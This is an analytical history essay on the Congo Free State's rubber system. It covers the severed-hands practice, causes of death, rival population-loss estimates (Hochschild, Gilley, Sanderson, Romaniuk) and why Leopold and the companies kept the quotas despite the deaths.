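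In a letter printed with Casement's report, the missionary John Whitehead described meeting a chief on his way home from prison. The local post had doubled the rubber tax on the chief's town that year and had then chained him up to get three more baskets. The chief was wearing the medal that the state gave to chiefs it recognised. He held it out and asked whether people did such things in Whitehead's country.

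Jailing a chief could bring in the missing rubber, but it also made him look powerless to his people. He was then less able to get them to work, so the agent needed sentries even more. Some chiefs went into hiding, and others refused to deal with Europeans at all. The commissioners wanted the state to restore the chiefs' authority and let them collect the tax instead. Most of the missionaries whom Macalpine consulted thought this would turn the chiefs into new sentries, since nobody could make people gather rubber without guns.

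### Armed expeditions

The agent at Bongandanga defended his methods to Casement by comparing them with the army's. If a whole village refused to work, he said, the soldiers' punishments would be so terrible that it was better to leave him to his milder ones.

The commander of the concession's police was based near Abir's headquarters at Basankusu, travelled on the company's steamers and was in effect a guest of its agents. The commissioners found that he had never reported anything illegal to his superiors. Companies were not supposed to mount their own expeditions, and the governor-general reminded them of this in October 1900, but several did anyway.

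According to Macalpine's summary, an officer on a typical expedition received little more than written orders to recall the villagers to their duty. The people fled when they heard the soldiers coming. The soldiers occupied the empty village or its fields and waited until hunger drove people back, then seized them and made them find the chief. If nobody came, patrols searched the forest. Most of the murders that witnesses attributed to soldiers happened on these patrols, which often went out without a European despite repeated orders against this. Some officers later reported "booty" and "prisoners of war" from villages that had not resisted and were only late with their deliveries.

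An expedition could make it harder for a village to pay. One village on Lake Tumba, where the state had replaced the rubber tax with a tax in food, was three weeks behind with its fish. Soldiers took ten men and eight canoes. Two of the men died on their way home and two more died soon afterwards. The soldiers returned only the old canoes. A neighbour told Casement he thought this was stupid, because the village needed the men and the canoes to catch fish.

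Survivors in the king's Crown Domain told a missionary who crossed it on foot that sentries had shot people who stopped to cook in the forest, to hurry the others along. The sentries had also shot people working in their fields, to teach them that their job was to collect rubber, and people whose baskets were light, to frighten the rest. In a letter printed with Casement's report, the missionary wrote that he had asked what use this was, since fewer people could not bring more rubber, and that the survivors said they did not understand it either.

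Each shooting had some purpose at the time, and together they helped empty the district. A new officer had since taken over and was slowly winning a few people back, though a colleague had written telling him to talk less and shoot more.

### Hands and cartridges

An officer who sent soldiers out on their own could not see whether they wasted their ammunition or used it to hunt. According to Lowes and Montero, a soldier therefore had to bring back a human hand for every cartridge he used. A man who took out twenty cartridges and returned twelve would owe eight hands. The hands were smoked to preserve them, and European agents collected them.

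Soldiers had to bring back a severed hand for each cartridge they used. The rule was meant to save cartridges, but a hand did not prove how a cartridge had been used. A soldier who had missed, or had shot an antelope, could make up the number with a hand from anyone, including a child or a wounded person who was still alive, and this was safer for him than coming back with too few.

A hand also did not show why its owner had died. Near Lake Tumba, soldiers called some people in canoes to the bank, tied them up, shot them and cut off their right hands. The soldiers' leader falsely reported that the victims had been escaping to French territory. One of them was a chief returning from delivering a message for the soldiers' own officer. The officer shot two of the soldiers, but not their leader.

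Refugees from the Crown Domain told Casement that European officers there had demanded a different proof, complaining that their soldiers killed only women. The refugees said the soldiers then brought the officers the genitals of dead men. Casement noted at the time that the refugees' stories seemed greatly exaggerated, if not false. He later received a letter from someone who had visited the district and heard the same account from soldiers.

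There is strong evidence that soldiers cut hands from the dead as proof of killing. Missionaries at Ikoko, on Lake Tumba, told the commissioners that in about 1895 they had seen a basket of a dozen to twenty hands in a soldiers' canoe. One also reported seeing hands, apparently smoked, tied to a stick in another canoe. Both canoes were heading for the state post at Bikoro. It is harder to establish how widely officers matched hands to cartridges one for one.

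There is also good evidence that living people lost their hands. Three people whom the commissioners examined each said that they had been wounded when soldiers or sentries attacked their village, and that a man who thought they were dead had cut off a hand. People on the Lulongo brought Casement a boy of about seven whose right hand was missing. They said that La Lulanga sentries had attacked the town because it had not supplied enough rubber, and that one of them had knocked the boy down with his gun and cut off the hand. The sentries had then carried it away with the hand of the chief, whom they had killed. Such survivors were probably a small part of the total. Casement learned of six mutilated people from around Lake Tumba, five of whom had died by the time he arrived.

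Some cases of mutilation were not what they first seemed. A boy of about fifteen accused a sentry, face to face, of cutting off his left hand, and Casement considered the charge proved. The boy appears to be Epondo, who later told the commissioners at Coquilhatville that he had lost the hand while hunting with his master. He may have invented the first story, or someone may have pressured him into telling the second. The commissioners also saw a child who had lost a hand and a foot, and a woman who had lost a foot. Sentries had cut them off to steal the victims' copper rings.

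There is much weaker evidence for the popular belief that Europeans ordered hands cut off as the regular punishment for missing a quota. The commissioners looked for a case in which a European had mutilated a living person or ordered it, and found no witness who described one. Leopold had appointed them, but they accused his agents of many other abuses. They also thought it more than probable that some officers had tolerated the taking of hands in the early years, and that this had led soldiers to mutilate people who were still alive.

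The commissioners called the cutting of hands an old African custom. The missionaries whom Macalpine consulted all denied this. They knew of skulls and lower jaws being used as trophies, but said that sentries had recently begun taking hands to satisfy their European chiefs. The demand for proof created the practice if the missionaries were right, and gave soldiers a new reason to continue it if the commissioners were.

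Villagers came to use hands as evidence too. A man from Wala, in Abir's territory, brought his child's hand and foot to the mission at Baringa and then to the company's post, to show that a sentry had murdered the child. The commissioners wrote that the father had cut them off himself. The missionaries who met him said the sentries had cut up the body, and the father had rushed forward and seized what he could.

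## How people died, and how many

Nobody recorded most of the deaths in the Congo Free State, and the severed hands were about the closest thing the state had to a count of the people it killed. Officers called their punitive expeditions *promenades*, or walks, and Roes notes that state papers contain little about the casualties. Far more people died of disease and hunger than of shooting, and villages also emptied because the birth rate fell. Disease and hunger had killed people in central Africa long before Leopold, so the size of the disaster depends on how many of these deaths forced labour caused.

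### Violence and prison

Direct killing is most clearly linked to the system, because sentries would not have shot people over underweight baskets of rubber if there had been no quota. The number killed is disputed. In *The Ghost Still Haunts*, an exchange with the political scientist Bruce Gilley, Hochschild writes that tens of thousands of people were killed outright or died in rebellions. Gilley, who defends colonial rule, had started the dispute with *King Hochschild's Hoax* (The American Conservative, 2023), where he put the deaths in fighting over rubber at about 10,000, based on confirmed cases.

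A count of confirmed cases will be too low when officers did not report the dead. Hochschild mentions a record of 1,308 hands that one official, Léon Fiévez, received in a single day. If each hand represented one death, that day's count would be about an eighth of Gilley's total. The chief told the commissioners that sentries had killed 120 people in his village, and the same losses in 84 villages would exceed 10,000 deaths. Both figures are uncertain, because soldiers sometimes cut hands from the living and the commissioners did not vouch for the chief's count. Still, the true number of deaths could easily be several times the confirmed number.

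In a more careful estimate for one people, the historian Jan Vansina concluded that violence killed less than 5 per cent of the population of the Kuba kingdom, in the Kasai region. The same share of a country of 10 to 20 million would be at most 500,000 to a million people, but nobody has shown that the Kuba were typical.

Some people would have died violently even without Leopold's rule. Slave and ivory traders from Zanzibar and Sudan had raided the east and north since about 1860, and one missionary guessed that seven people died for every slave they sold. The state's war against the Zanzibari traders also killed many people, but it ended most of this raiding and must have saved lives in the east. The two largest rubber companies worked mainly in the centre and north-west, so the end of the raids mostly helped people other than those the sentries shot.

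Deaths in custody are just as easy to attribute to the quota, since the women were in prison only because of it. In 1899 three to ten prisoners a day died at each of the Abir posts of Bongandanga and Mompono. Those must have been bad months, because if all twenty or so Abir posts had lost three prisoners a day for a year, about 22,000 people would have died, nearly half the number of collectors on the company's books.

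The state also took custody of children, many of them orphans, and sent them to mission schools to become workers or soldiers. On one march, 108 boys set out, 62 arrived, and eight of those died soon afterwards.

### Hunger, exhaustion and flight

Forest villages grew their food on patches that wore out after a few harvests. Men felled trees to clear new patches, and women did much of the planting. Once the men spent most of their time looking for rubber, nobody cleared new land. The women replanted exhausted fields and harvested less, and the sentries took crops and animals. Villagers then had to give the posts a share of what was left.

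Missionaries reported a famine around the post of Bonginda in 1899 and a "terrible famine" across Abir's concession in 1900, the year of the company's highest profit. The timing and location suggest that the rubber tax was a cause. Elsewhere, expeditions caused famine more directly by burning crops, as did large military columns that raided for food wherever they passed. But Roes also lists failed harvests among the causes of famine, and some harvests would have failed under any government.

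The work itself killed people, though the number is hard to establish. Collectors slept in the forest for days and had poor food. On the lower river, porters carried everything past the rapids until the railway from Matadi to Léopoldville opened in 1898. Smallpox, dysentery and other diseases spread through the railway camps. The state brought in 540 Chinese labourers, of whom 300 died or left.

Some of these deaths were avoidable, as a later railway shows. Anatole Romaniuk's *La démographie de la RD du Congo sous le régime du colonialisme* (2013) describes the line the Belgian administration built from Katanga to the Kasai between 1923 and 1928, with up to 15,000 workers. When smallpox appeared, doctors vaccinated the men, and there was no major loss of life. Smallpox vaccine had existed for nearly a century when work on the first line began. Romaniuk, a demographer who worked in the Belgian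 Congo in the 1950s, nevertheless thinks porterage and railway building had only local effects, since the first railway employed about 2,000 African workers, many of them from West Africa.

Flight is the hardest of these causes to count. Hochschild writes that people who fled the rubber tax often had nowhere to go but deep into the rainforest, where they found little food or shelter and died. Others crossed into the French Congo or settled with relatives and lived. A missionary who returned to an empty village could not tell from it whether the people had died or survived elsewhere. So flight added to the deaths, but it also made the population loss in many places look larger than it was.

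### Epidemics

Disease killed more people than anything else, and historians disagree most about who or what was to blame for these deaths. Tsetse flies carry the parasite that causes sleeping sickness, which is nearly always fatal without treatment. By one estimate, it killed half a million people in 1901 alone. Smallpox spread from person to person. Both diseases were in the region before the Congo Free State existed.

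The state's steamers, soldiers and porters travelled on a new scale between districts that had previously had little contact, and fugitives carried infections further. Roes writes that sleeping sickness and smallpox spread along these routes to people already weakened by hunger and exhaustion. He considers the effect large but impossible to measure. Several Belgian historians reply that Europeans bore little responsibility for the epidemics. They are partly right about the steamers, since any government that opened the river to trade would have moved people and their infections along it. But this does not excuse the hunger, because people would have been better able to survive an illness if the state had traded for rubber instead of sending men into the forest for ten days out of fourteen.

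Violence may directly cause only a small share of the deaths in such a disaster. Roes cites a 2007 report on the Democratic Republic of the Congo by the International Rescue Committee, a relief organisation, which attributed 5.4 million deaths to the fighting and its effects. Violence directly caused only 0.4 per cent of them, or about 22,000. Most of the others died of infections, malnutrition or complications around birth. A low count of shootings in Leopold's time therefore does not indicate whether the total was low or high, and nobody measured a normal death rate in 1885 with which to compare the later one.

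Population fell outside the rubber areas as well as within them, so rubber extraction cannot explain the whole decline. Sharp falls in places that the major epidemics missed suggest that disease does not fully explain it either.

The causes of population loss could be mixed even in a single place, as among the Kuba. Vansina had believed for years that the region's population fell by half, but in *Being Colonized* (2010) he called that conclusion mistaken. According to the revised account, which Gilley gives in his reply to Hochschild, the Kuba population grew until about 1900 and then fell by around 25 per cent by 1919. Conflict with the state explained perhaps a fifth of that fall, or 5 per cent of the population. Much of the rest was due to disease and to the departure of many of the kingdom's slaves after they were freed in 1910.

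Gilley takes this as evidence that the state was a minor factor. But the Kuba population was growing while the kingdom was independent, and in the passage Gilley quotes, Vansina dates the start of the decline to the state's conquest in 1900.

### The children who were not born

Villages also shrank because many women could not have children. The best evidence comes from a national survey that Romaniuk directed in 1955–57. His interviewers asked women of all ages about the children they had borne. The oldest had started their families in the early 1900s. The table gives the percentage who had never borne a living child.

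| District | Aged 25–29 | Aged 35–44 | Aged 45–54 | Over 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemena | 9.4 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| South Kivu | 7.1 | 5.6 | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| Maniema | 27.9 | 27.0 | 23.5 | 34.3 |
| Équateur | 39.1 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 27.8 |
| Tshuapa | 44.1 | 38.4 | 33.0 | 24.7 |
| Bas-Uele | 50.7 | 44.7 | 37.3 | 25.5 |
| Whole country | 22.1 | 22.3 | 20.5 | 17.6 |

Romaniuk blames venereal disease. Untreated gonorrhoea can block the fallopian tubes, and syphilis causes miscarriages and stillbirths. Across 24 districts, the birth rate was lower where a larger share of women were childless, with a correlation of −0.92. Districts with more new cases of syphilis also had fewer births.

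Romaniuk thinks the infections arrived with the slave raiders, before Leopold's men. The raiders came from Zanzibar and Sudan, where infertility was already common, and were early to reach Maniema, in the east. This would explain why Maniema is the only district in the table where childlessness was highest among the oldest women. Romaniuk also thinks that writers have blamed rubber for too much. The concessions covered no more than a quarter of the country, and the boom lasted less than twenty years. Ubangi, in the north-west, was in the rubber zone, yet it had a high birth rate in the 1950s, as did Gemena, which is part of Ubangi.

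This argument is convincing for Maniema but weaker for the centre of the country. Romaniuk acknowledges that most of the rubber territories lie inside the zone of high infertility. He treats this overlap as a misleading coincidence, yet he relies on a similar overlap with slave raiding to identify the cause of the infertility.

Équateur and Tshuapa included much of Abir's old concession. Their oldest women were about five times as likely to be childless as those in Gemena, and childlessness was even more common among the women born after them. So the infections were widespread there by the rubber years or soon after, and they kept spreading after Leopold's rule ended. A survey of women who were alive in 1955 cannot show whether the diseases arrived before the sentries did. But soldiers and sentries who moved between posts and took women by force would have spread them either way, and Romaniuk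 describes a second phase under European rule in which the movement of people carried infection well beyond the areas first affected.

Hochschild also attributes the missing births to the separation of couples, with the men in the forest and their wives held hostage. Romaniuk offers some evidence against this. In the 1950s, the districts of Kwango and Cataractes had fewer than 80 men for every 100 women because so many men had left to work in the towns, yet women there had about eight children each. The men came and went, and polygamy was common. But these women still lived at home and had their fields, unlike the starving hostages of the Free State.

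The authorities noticed that births were low but misjudged the cause. In 1912 the colony's Commission for the Protection of Natives, meeting for the first time under Belgian rule, blamed abortion and wanted the police to punish it without mercy, although doctors were already pointing to venereal disease. Likaka (2006), in *Colonial Response to Population Depletion in Early Congo, ca. 1890–1936*, shows that officials, companies and missions all tried to slow the loss of people "for the sake of agriculture and mines", even when the wish for quick profits was strongest. Romaniuk saw the effects of low fertility in 1956 in a village in Tshuapa, where women crowded round him asking for medicine to have children, even though he told them he was not a doctor.

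Births matter to the death toll because a population can collapse even if mortality doesn't rise. Romaniuk modelled this by fixing life expectancy at 25 years and changing only the share of women who stayed childless. When 6 per cent were childless, there were 58 births and 43 deaths a year per 1,000 people. When 50 per cent were childless, as in the worst districts, there were 22 births and 42 deaths.

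If two villages of 1,000 people each kept these rates for 23 years, the lifetime of the Congo Free State, the healthy village would grow to about 1,410 people and the infertile one would shrink to about 630. The infertile village would then have 780 fewer people than it would otherwise have had, which is its population deficit, but no excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected.

### Guesses and local counts

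Nobody counted the population in 1885. Stanley made an influential early estimate by judging how many people lived along the riverbanks he passed and applying similar densities to country he had never seen. His total was more than 40 million, and correcting an arithmetic error reduced it to about 28 million. People gathered along the river to fish and trade, so the population density there was a poor guide to the density in the forest beyond.

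Other travellers' estimates were little better. Georg Schweinfurth, a German explorer, estimated the two main peoples of the Uele region in the north at 3 million combined, while an officer who had spent two years there thought the region held 6 million. E. D. Morel, the journalist who led the campaign against Leopold, used a figure of 20 million for the whole country. The historians Roger Louis and Jean Stengers called such starting figures "wild guesses" and the losses that Morel and others derived from them "figments of the imagination".

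Missionaries sometimes counted the people around them, and their counts are better evidence, though for much smaller places. The missionary John Whitehead estimated that the villages of Lukolela, on the main river, had at least 6,000 people in 1891. He counted 719 in 1896 and 352 in 1903, so the population fell by about half between the two counts, even if the 1891 estimate is wrong. People there told Casement that the causes were sleeping sickness, general ill health, lack of food, and how officials obtained labour and goods.

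Such counts are good evidence of local catastrophe but a poor basis for estimating deaths across the country. Sleeping sickness was severe along the river, where the missions and state posts also stood, and missionaries were more likely to write about a dying village than a thriving one.

In a 2000 article in *Population*, the Belgian demographer Jean-Paul Sanderson reviewed what colonial writers published about the Congo's population between 1885 and 1955. He found that they were very pessimistic, despite the official line, but had no reliable data to support their view. He also points out that people in every period see population through their own worries, and France on the eve of the First World War was afraid of its own depopulation. The belief in a great loss was therefore not an invention of Leopold's foreign enemies, though it was not based on measurement.

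### The case for half

The best-known estimate is that the population fell by half, or about 10 million people. Hochschild took it from several sources that seemed to agree. In 1919 the Commission for the Protection of Natives estimated that the population had been "reduced by half". Vansina agreed in an interview with Hochschild. The demographer Léon de Saint Moulin thought the loss was at least a third and possibly half, and the Congolese historian Isidore Ndaywel è Nziem put the loss at 10 million.

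The estimate that the population fell by 10 million combines a 1924 census figure of about 10 million people with the assumption that the population had halved. Together these imply an earlier population of 20 million, which nobody had counted. The assumption came largely from people generalising about the places they knew.

Several of these pieces of evidence have weakened. Vansina withdrew his claim that the Kuba population fell by half. Gilley says the commission wrote only that the population had halved "in some areas", and that the Harvard study that made the remark known in 1928 quoted it to reject it. He adds that Saint Moulin blamed the decline on sleeping sickness, smallpox, influenza and venereal disease, and that Ndaywel put the toll at 13 million in one edition of his book and 5 to 10 million in another.

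Extrapolating from losses in the rubber districts to the whole country is also risky. Gilley estimates that the main rubber area covered 15 per cent of the territory and held a fifth of the population. If the country had 15 million inhabitants, about 3 million lived in that area, and losing half of them would mean a loss of 1.5 million. Drawing the boundary more widely would raise this figure, and Roes is certain that the crisis was severe well beyond the rubber areas. But a national loss of 10 million would require enormous losses in places for which there is very little evidence.

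Hochschild's figure of 10 million is an estimate of population loss from every cause between 1880 and 1920, a longer period than Leopold's rule. That period includes the First World War, when the army needed great numbers of porters, and the influenza of 1918–19. Hochschild says that killing accounts for a small part of the loss, though readers have often taken the figure as the number of people Leopold killed.

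### Working backwards from the 1950s

Demographers can also work backward from the 1950s, when the colony had much better data. Sanderson's doctoral thesis, *La démographie du Congo sous la colonisation belge*, uses back-projection to estimate the population from 1955 back to 1885. This method starts with the number of people of each age. A life table gives the chance of surviving from one age to the next, so the demographer can calculate how many people must have been alive a few years earlier to leave that many survivors. Repeating the step reconstructs the population further back.

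Colonial sources understated mortality, so Sanderson used model life tables, which demographers build from populations with good records. He matched them to the age structure of the Congolese population.

The method is least reliable for the crisis years. In 1955 only people over 70 had been alive in 1885, and few people lived that long. The demographer has to assume how deadly the crisis years were, which is the point in dispute. Villages that died out entirely left nobody for a later census to count. Age pyramids, which show how many people belong to each age group, are also limited, because a small generation may mean that many infants died or that few were born.

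In 2020 Sanderson published three scenarios of population decline. He put the 1885 population at 10 to 15 million and the loss at about 1.2 to 5 million. He thought the smallest loss was the most reasonable on demographic grounds and the largest was extreme but possible.

Romaniuk's model helps to explain why a toll of 10 million is hard to reach. For a population to fall from 20 million in 1885 to 10 million in 1924, deaths must exceed births by about 18 per 1,000 people in an average year. In his model, healthy districts such as Gemena would have had some 58 births and 43 deaths per 1,000 people in a normal year. To shrink that fast, they would have needed about 76 deaths per 1,000 every year for four decades. An epidemic can raise deaths that much in one district for a few years, but it is difficult to see how they could have stayed that high across most of the country for so long. Infertile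 districts could have shrunk that fast with hardly any extra deaths, but then most of the population loss would be due to low birth rates.

### The agnostics and the denial

Stengers and the historian Guy Vanthemsche argue that the early figures are too poor to support any national total, that conditions varied greatly between regions, and that epidemics caused much of the loss of life. Roes agrees that no firm number can be established, but objects to using that uncertainty as a reason to drop the subject. Both Africans and Europeans testified to population decline in most parts of the country. He would rather historians map the decline district by district than argue about the total. He adds that most of those who reject the high figures accept that, even if the toll was much lower, the system was brutal and caused widespread death.

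Gilley goes much further. In his original article he wrote that the population probably rose slightly, from between 8 and 11 million in 1885 to between 10 and 12 million in 1908, and that the state saved far more lives than it took. He claimed that any declines happened outside its effective control. Hochschild answered that most scholars would consider this nonsense. He cited the estimates that the population fell by a third or a half, and explained how forced labour led to hunger, disease and fewer births. In his rejoinder, Gilley instead put the population at around 8 to 10 million throughout the period, and said that dozens of serious demographers and statisticians supported him.

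Some of the people Gilley names do not agree with him. Romaniuk, one of them, writes that depopulation did take place in the central basin and the north-east. He estimates that in the 1950s a quarter of the population still lived in areas with too few births to replace the dead, and around 1900 the share may have been twice as high. Growth elsewhere could have kept the national total level, so this does not refute Gilley's figures. But the areas of decline included Équateur and Tshuapa, the districts where the state and its companies were busiest collecting rubber. Vanthemsche, whom Gilley also names, doubts the data, and the same doubt applies to a claim that the population did not change.

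Gilley uses Sanderson too, as evidence that the population fell from 10.5 million in 1885 to 10 million in 1910. Even the smallest decline in Sanderson's 2020 scenarios is more than twice that. Gilley's criticism of the estimated loss of 10 million is stronger, though it doesn't show that there was no loss. Vansina's change of mind is a problem for anyone who still relies on the interview.

### One census and many possible losses

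Estimates of how many people died depend mostly on the population assumed for 1885. The table uses the 1924 census figure of 10 million throughout and changes only the 1885 figure.

| Population in 1885 (millions) | Loss by 1924 (millions) | Share lost | Who comes close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0% | Gilley |
| 11.2 | 1.2 | 11% | Sanderson's lowest scenario |
| 12.5 | 2.5 | 20% | |
| 15 | 5 | 33% | Sanderson's highest scenario; Saint Moulin's minimum |
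| 20 | 10 | 50% | Hochschild |
| 28 | 18 | 64% | Stanley's corrected figure |

Every million added to the guess for the 1885 population adds a million to the estimated loss. Starting with 20 million instead of 15 million doubles the loss without any new evidence about the years in between. The census also has errors, but they matter less. If it missed a tenth of the people, the true population in 1924 was 11.1 million and every loss in the table shrinks by 1.1 million. A loss of between one and five million fits the evidence best, though the upper limit is much less certain than the lower one.

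The population deficit could be larger or smaller than the loss, because it also depends on how the population would have changed without the regime. Suppose the population was 15 million in 1885. If it would otherwise have grown by half a per cent a year, it would have reached 18.2 million by 1924, and the deficit is 8.2 million. If slave raids and disease would have reduced it by half a per cent a year, it would have fallen to 12.3 million, and the deficit is 2.3 million. The assumed growth rate alone can therefore change the deficit by almost six million.

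A population decline can reflect missing births as well as excess deaths. Suppose a population of 15 million would otherwise have held steady but fell by 5 million. If the birth rate did not change, all 5 million were excess deaths. If it fell by five births per 1,000 people a year, about 2.4 million of the loss was missing births and 2.6 million was excess deaths. If it fell by ten, missing births accounted for nearly all of the loss.

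Romaniuk's figures suggest that the birth rate fell substantially. In his model, each additional percentage point of childless women corresponds to roughly one fewer birth per 1,000 people. Among women over 55, 17.6 per cent were childless nationally, against about 5 per cent in the healthy districts, so their generation may have had around twelve fewer births per 1,000 people than normal. These women had most of their children in the second half of the period, so the shortfall averages about six per 1,000 over all 39 years. That amounts to 2.9 million missing births, which leaves roughly 2.1 million excess deaths.

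The figure of 2.1 million is a rough calculation built on Sanderson's highest scenario. It would cover deaths from every cause up to 1924, including sixteen years of Belgian rule. Vansina estimated that the influenza of 1918–19 killed one person in twenty, which would be about half a million of those deaths.

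## Why the deaths did not stop the system, and what did

Agents could not collect rubber taxes from people who had died or fled, so even an employer who cared nothing for his workers had a reason to keep them alive. Yet agents and officials starved hostages, kept men away from their fields and sent soldiers against villages that were late with deliveries, and they continued as the villages emptied.

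### Who lost when a collector died

The deaths did not stop the system partly because agents earned commissions and served short postings, so they lost very little when people died. State officials had similar incentives. The state had formally abolished bonuses, but Plasman found that in 1898 it promised one senior official 15,000 francs if his district's rubber exceeded thirty tonnes for two months running.

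The companies' behaviour is harder to explain, because their leases ran for decades and their directors could have restrained the agents. But the companies did not own their collectors. A slaveholder who works a man to death loses the price he paid for him, whereas Abir had paid nothing for the men on its lists and could lose thousands of them without writing off any money.

When a rubber collector died, other people could still gather the rubber he would have collected for Abir. Van Oost and Henriet explain in *After Red Rubber*, a study of the northern Aruwimi district just after Leopold's rule, that the wild vines withered once collectors had cut them. The forest therefore held a limited stock, and the vines a dead man would have cut were still there for his neighbours. His death reduced the company's total harvest only if it ran short of collectors before the vines ran out.

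A collector's life was also worth less to the company each year. If a collector brought in about 170 francs a year after costs, as in 1903, a man working from 1900 until 1906, when Abir's rubber was nearly gone, would have earned the company about 1,000 francs. A man working from 1904 would have earned it 340 francs at most. There is no sign that anyone at Abir worked this out, but every year of overcutting shortened how long the company would need its collectors.

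For a while, the companies could also make up for lost collectors by adding villages. Roes writes that the state and the companies steadily opened new posts to bring more forest into production. Collectors strip the forest nearest their post and then work outwards. Going twice as far gives them access to four times the area, so they can keep up their deliveries for years by walking further, until they meet collectors from the next post. Harms dates the crisis in Abir's territory to the time when the stripped areas merged.

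Agents made villagers carry permits and sent soldiers after those who fled, so they knew they could not do without their labor. This does not fully fit the belief that villagers were replaceable. Roes finds that senior officials accepted high mortality among workers as an unavoidable result of progress, which the benefits of European rule would eventually outweigh. An official who believed this could regret the deaths and still see no reason to stop.

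When villagers killed a sentry or cut down vines, many officials saw no remedy except more terror, which drove more collectors into hiding. Roes also warns against assuming that the agents calculated all their violence. Many were young, isolated and free to do as they liked, and they grew more brutal with practice. Some of the killing was wasteful even if an agent cared only about his commission.

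### A fixed quota in a shrinking forest

A simple model shows how a village could collapse without any increase in its quota. Suppose that 100 men owe 400 kilograms of dried rubber a fortnight, the usual 4 kilograms each. As the nearby vines disappear, each kilogram takes more days of walking, searching and tapping. The time each man spends in the forest is then:

days per man = 400 × days per kilogram ÷ number of men

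The table compares the full village with one that has lost a fifth of its men but still owes the same amount. The last column shows how much the full village would deliver if each man worked only the legal forty hours a month, about 2.3 days a fortnight.

| Days needed per kilogram | Days per man, 100 men | Days per man, 80 men | Kilograms delivered within the legal limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 230 |
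| 1.5 | 6 | 7.5 | 153 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 | 115 |
| 2.5 | 10 | 12.5 | 92 |
| 3 | 12 | 15 | 77 |

If each kilogram takes 2.5 days to gather, the men in the full village of 100 must each spend ten days out of fourteen in the forest, as men did at Baringa. If twenty die or flee and nobody corrects the list, the other eighty need 12.5 days. If the sentry then jails eight of them for falling short, the remaining 72 need almost all fourteen. At three days per kilogram, even the eighty would need fifteen days, so they could not meet the quota however hard the sentries beat them.

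Until that point the village can still deliver its 400 kilograms. An agent who looked only at his scales would see no difference between the first row and the fourth, although the men's time at home has fallen from ten days to four. The fields and families suffer before the rubber supply suddenly fails. Abir's output followed a similar course, rising until 1903 and then falling by more than half within a year, though the rise came partly from new villages and not just from longer days.

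As vines became scarcer and the work harder, a quota in kilograms forced collectors to work longer, whereas a limit on hours would have reduced the company's deliveries. The decree of November 1903 limited hours, but it came with a complicated system for converting labour into amounts of produce. According to Roes, this gave officials considerable discretion in practice. An official could record forty hours and still demand the kilograms he wanted.

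### Courts and inspectors

The state had few people to enforce its laws against ill-treatment. Plasman counts no more than about twenty deputy prosecutors in 1904, or one for every 115,000 square kilometres, an area nearly four times the size of Belgium. They depended on hundreds of police officers whom the state recruited from its own agents. District commissioners were the local judges, so the man who had to deliver a district's rubber also tried crimes committed to get it. The Lake Leopold II district, which contained much of the king's Crown Domain, had no civil court until 1906.

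In 1899 the government at Boma admitted in circulars to its staff that crimes came to light only by chance, that some had become habits, and that employees felt they would not be punished. Prosecutors mostly pursued crimes that outsiders could see, and Governor Wahis appears to have ordered prosecutions only in the most blatant cases, near Protestant missions. CCCOnline's *The Belgian Congo* credits Casement's report with the arrest and punishment of white officials for killings on a rubber expedition in 1903.

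More judges would not have been enough, because some of the existing ones thought the violence was necessary. In December 1903 Baron Nisco, the acting president of the appeal court at Boma, wrote that the violence Europeans routinely used against Africans had no legal basis. But he thought the authorities had to tolerate it, because the law gave Europeans too few other ways to make unwilling people obey. Within a year Leopold appointed him to the three-man commission that investigated the abuses.

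The companies found ways around the rules that the state did try to enforce. In October 1900, after mass killings in Anversoise's territory, the state cut back the companies' police powers. Company posts could use guns only in self-defence and had to call in the Force Publique for anything else. Plasman reports that the companies responded by bribing officials, threatening villagers with floggings and dressing their own men in army uniforms.

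Leopold created the Commission for the Protection of Natives in 1896, while foreign newspapers were attacking his state, but gave it no power. Plasman calls it a publicity stunt and almost an empty shell.

Leopold's government put more effort into answering its critics. It ran a press bureau from 1903 to 1908, and Roes notes that paid propaganda circulated in Belgium alongside fierce criticism. The regime's defenders said that any abuses were in the past and that the English campaign had base motives. The Spectator's *The Congo Report* (1905) said Belgians had generally been inclined to believe this. The propaganda could therefore discredit a missionary's story without disproving it, by making it look like part of a British plot.

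### What Leopold and Brussels knew

Plasman's study of letters and official papers lets readers work out when the government learned much of what it knew and compare that with what it did.

| Date | What reached Brussels | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| 1885 | Sir Francis de Winton, who runs the territory, confirms to Leopold that agents flog African staff for the slightest reason | Gives no direct order; a law of 1888 tells officials to be firm but kind |
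| 1891 | George Washington Williams, an African American writer, accuses the state of cruelty | Van Eetvelde, who knows how savage several officers are, advises against a public argument |
| 1896 | British and German newspapers attack the state | Creates the protection commission, then adds inspectors and career magistrates |
| 1899–1900 | News arrives of mass killings of the Budja people in Anversoise's territory | Leopold demands severe orders and allows the prosecution of Lothaire, the company's director in Africa |
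| 1902 | Charles Liebrechts, head of the interior department, writes that men in the Upper Ituri still behave "like wild beasts" | Makes no general reform |
| 1903 | The British parliament debates the Congo in May | Limits forced labour to forty hours a month in November |
| 1905 | The state's own commission confirms the abuses | Prepares the reform decrees of 1906 |

Leopold knew about routine flogging from the first year of his state, and about mass killing by early 1900 at the latest. How much he knew in between is less certain. He learned of the Budja killings from outside the administration, and his anger suggests that his officials had not told him everything.

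Liebrechts had a reason to keep information from the king. His father-in-law was a founding shareholder of Anversoise, and his brother Louis had been one of its directors in Africa. The magistrate De Saegher accused Louis of several serious abuses and Liebrechts of protecting him from Brussels. Plasman thinks Liebrechts may have misinformed the king, but notes that much of the criticism was gossip among officials trying to decide who was to blame.

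The king's distance from the daily running of the state is another partial excuse. In the early 1880s he checked every detail of Stanley's expedition. By the 1900s he was old and often abroad, and the department heads ran the state as long as they did not interfere with his revenue or his plans for the Nile. Seven men held the governorship between 1897 and 1908, so none had much time to gain authority over officers who were used to doing as they pleased. Plasman concludes that the system largely ran itself after 1897.

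But Leopold could still have changed the system, and what he did after 1900 matters more than what he might not have known earlier. He had been furious about the Budja killings, yet the quotas stayed in place, and Abir's output kept growing until 1903. He had also worried about the state's reputation, writing to van Eetvelde in September 1896 that they could not sit with folded arms: "We are banished from civilisation." Each burst of activity followed a scandal and left the quotas unchanged.

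Leopold's advisers drafted the reforms of 1906 after his own commission had confirmed the abuses. They agreed to reduce the amount of forced labour, but the king insisted that the changes must not affect revenue. In about 1909, van Eetvelde explained that Leopold had begun a programme of grand building in Belgium, paid for with Congo loans, and did not want to give it up at the end of his life.

Leopold had been told that people were dying to produce this revenue, and he chose to keep the income rather than give it up to save lives. The choice does not show that he wanted anyone dead, and his anger in 1900 suggests that he could be shocked.

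### The collapse of Abir

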